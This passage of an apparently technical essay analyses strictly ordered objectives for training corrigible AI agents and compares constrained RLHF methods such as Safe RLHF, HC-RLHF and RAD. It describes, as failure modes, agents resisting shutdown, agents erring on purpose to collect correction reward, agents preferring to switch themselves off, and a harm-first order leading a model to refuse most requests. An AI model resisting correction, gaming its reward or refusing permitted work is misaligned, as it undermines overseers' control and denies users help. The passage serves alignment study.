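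The argument for making corrigibility an agent's only goal is that any other goal gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. Strictly ranking corrigibility above the task answers this in theory, because the task then has no weight against corrigibility. The argument presumably still applies wherever a tolerance, an estimation error or a flaw in the corrigibility reward gives the task some influence. Potham and Harms propose tests on models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters but report no results. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed.

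### What a strict order would offer a corrigible agent

No theorem or experiment on lexicographic learning uses a reward for accepting correction, so the points below are inferences from how the algorithms behave on other problems.

With action filtering, the Q-values for obeying corrections don't depend on the task reward. An agent that could get a thousand times more task reward by ignoring a correction should therefore still learn to obey it. This matters most for tasks whose value nobody can bound in advance. Nayebi's weighted sum needs a bound B on the task utility, and the designer has to clip or rescale any larger utility.

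The size of the task rewards affects the learning more than the final policy. In the Lagrangian example, the agent chose C for 200 updates while the multiplier rose to 80. If the task rewards were a thousand times larger, the multiplier would have to reach 80,000, and at the same rate the agent would choose C for 200,000 updates.

With a strict order, the designer also doesn't have to decide in advance how corrigible the agent can be. This would help when perfect obedience is impossible, for example if two supervisors give conflicting instructions or a message arrives garbled.

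Separate critics should make the agent's choices easier to inspect. In the running example, a weighted sum with a weight of 200 on obeying gives Q-values of 20,497 for A, 20,500 for B and 20,494 for C. An inspector couldn't tell from these sums that A is only worse at the task while C ignores corrections, but could tell from the separate Q-values on objective 1, which are 100, 100 and 99.95. Those Q-values are still only the critic's estimates of the corrigibility reward, and they may be wrong in exactly the situations that matter.

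### Learning by disobeying

The convergence theorem for filtered Q-learning holds only in the limit and requires the agent to try every action infinitely often. For a corrigible agent, those actions would include ignoring a shutdown command. Earlier work on corrigibility has a similar limitation. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some learning algorithms can tolerate repeated interruptions without learning the wrong thing, but *The Veto Variable* notes that their guarantee applies only to those algorithms and holds only in the limit.

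Developers could let the agent disobey in a simulator, where it does no harm, but an agent that learns to obey simulated corrections may not obey real ones. They could also train it on logged behaviour, as LexiSafe does for physical safety. The log would have to contain obedient responses to the kinds of correction the agent will face, including shutdown.

Nayebi's first utility depends only on the assistant's own move, so the designer can calculate it for every move without letting the agent try any. A fixed rule could then remove "act without permission" from the options before learning starts, much as Li and Czarnecki's driving agent used a handwritten rule against invalid lane changes. This works only for disobedience that can be identified from the action alone. If an action makes a later shutdown harder, the harm depends on what happens afterwards, so the agent has to learn it or plan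 for it.

### Errors in the corrigibility reward

The guarantees apply to the reward the designer writes, and small mistakes in it can have large effects. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each correction it obeys. An agent that rarely errs receives one correction every hundred steps, and one that errs on purpose receives ten. With a discount factor of 0.99, their returns on objective 1 are 1 and 10. The strict order therefore favours the second agent, however much task reward it loses. Under a weighted sum, a large enough loss of task reward would discourage deliberate mistakes.

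The designer could instead give −1 for each correction ignored and 0 otherwise. Careful and careless agents now tie, so the choice between them depends on the task. But if the agent accidentally ignores a correction once in every thousand steps, its expected return from staying on is −0.1 at a discount factor of 0.99, while its return from switching itself off is 0. The strict order would then favour switching off, which violates the third of Soares's requirements. A one-time penalty of 1 for unrequested shutdown corrects this at 0.99. At 0.9999, the expected return from staying on falls to −10, and the agent would again prefer to switch itself off.

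Nayebi argues that once the five utilities are separate, the remaining difficulty is the ordinary machine-learning problem of measuring each one accurately. For language models, Nayebi's paper suggests measuring deference by the probability that the model ends its output, truthfulness by checks against retrieved documents, and impact by distances between the model's internal representations, but it trains no model with these measures. Nayebi concedes that the honesty and impact measures work at the length of a chat, about 4,000 tokens, and that agents working for several hours would need richer data. A strict order makes accurate measurement harder than usual, because any error in a higher utility takes precedence over everything below it.

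### Ties, tolerance and long horizons

The task can influence a lexicographic agent only when actions tie on corrigibility. A learned model that scores how well each response accepts correction will rarely give two responses the same score, and without ties the agent would ignore the task. Nayebi's impact utility raises the same problem. The paper notes that if only one truthful message has the lowest impact, the assistant must send it regardless of its task utility.

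The simplest remedy is a coarse reward, such as Nayebi's +1 or −1 for deference, which gives many useful actions the same reward. This suits corrigibility better than it suits many other goals, because an agent either stops when told to or does not. But the actions' Q-values may still differ, because two actions can lead to slightly different chances of disobeying later.

The usual remedy for such small differences is a tolerance, but the loss it allows on the first objective grows with the horizon. Discounting adds to the problem because it can shrink the loss from resisting a distant shutdown enough to fit within the tolerance.

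A designer could reduce the tolerance in proportion to 1 − γ. However, the data needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a tolerance a hundred times smaller could take about ten thousand times as much data. The designer could instead raise the penalty for serious or irreversible acts. With a penalty of 100 and a discount factor of 0.99, resisting a shutdown 500 steps away would lower the Q-value by 0.66, far more than a tolerance of 0.01. However, the critic would then have to estimate much larger values with the same absolute accuracy.

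### When the agent cannot learn to be corrigible

In Skalse and colleagues' Intersection environment, agents improved on the second objective but not the first. If the same failure occurred in an agent trained to put corrigibility first and its task second, the agent would become good at its task but accept correction no more reliably than an untrained one. This would not be a graceful failure, because an agent that resists correction is more dangerous when it is more competent.

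The remedy suggested for that case is an absolute standard that the agent must meet before it trains on the second objective. Such a standard may be easier to apply to corrigibility than to road safety. If an agent obeys all 3,000 corrections in a set of independent tests, the designer can be about 95% confident that it disobeys fewer than one in a thousand, though only for corrections like those in the tests.

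### Constrained training of language models

Developers of language models already use methods that separate safety from usefulness, though they constrain a measure of harm instead of corrigibility. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to score highly while staying close to its starting point. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, collects separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmfulness and trains a separate model on each. Training then maximises the language model's expected helpfulness, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep its expected harm score at or below zero.

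Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test at the end. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some of the prompts and trains on the rest under a deliberately strict limit. It then measures the harm cost on the prompts that it set aside and accepts the model only if

```
average cost  +  t · (standard deviation / √m)   ≤   limit
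```

where m is the number of test prompts and t depends on the required confidence. If the model fails, the method returns no model. With 90% confidence, the chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most 10%. The guarantee assumes that the average cost follows a normal distribution and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. It also takes the learned cost model as the measure of harm.

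Chittepu and colleagues tested three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In 30 runs with the smallest, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. A method with a true failure rate of 10% would have no failures in 30 runs about 4% of the time, so the result only just supports the promised rate. Every model also passed the final test, so these runs include no case of the test rejecting an unsafe model. In single runs at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, HC-RLHF met all five limits and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the HC-RLHF model's response more helpful in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%, and more harmless in 46% and less harmless in 29%.

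Both methods limit an average, which can hide rare disasters. If 99% of responses have a harm cost of −1 and 1% have a cost of 50, the average is −0.49 and the model meets a limit of zero. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, therefore compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new model's cost should be no higher at any quantile, meaning that its median response, its worst 1% and every point in between should be no more harmful than the reference's. Their method, RAD, uses a measure that is easier to optimise:

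```
average over all quantiles of   max( 0 , reference cost − new cost )    ≥   κ
```

A Lagrange multiplier enforces this condition, and designers can give more weight to the worst quantiles. The paper reports responses that are less harmful than those from Safe RLHF, including on a benchmark unlike the training data, and similarly helpful.

As printed, however, the condition counts the quantiles where the new model is better and ignores those where it is worse. Suppose the reference model's cost is 0 on every response. The model with the 1% of disastrous responses scores 0.99 and passes for any κ up to that value, although its worst responses are far more harmful than the reference's. Putting more weight on the worst quantiles lowers this score, because the improvements in the other 99% then count for less.

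None of the three methods ranks its objectives strictly. Once a model meets the limit on harm, making it less harmful brings no further benefit, and any gain in helpfulness counts. EvoIdeator and the on-policy distillation method do set priorities among a language model's rewards, but they do not strictly protect the higher-priority ones either.

Developers could give Safe RLHF a strict priority order by minimising the harm cost first, then training for helpfulness with the level reached as a limit on that cost, as lexicographic PPO does. This would probably produce a poor assistant. The cost model gives almost every response a different score, and refusing may often have the lowest cost, so the strict order could favour refusing most requests. A reward for accepting correction should be less prone to this problem, because most responses do not involve a correction and would tie on that reward,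 which leaves helpfulness to decide between them.
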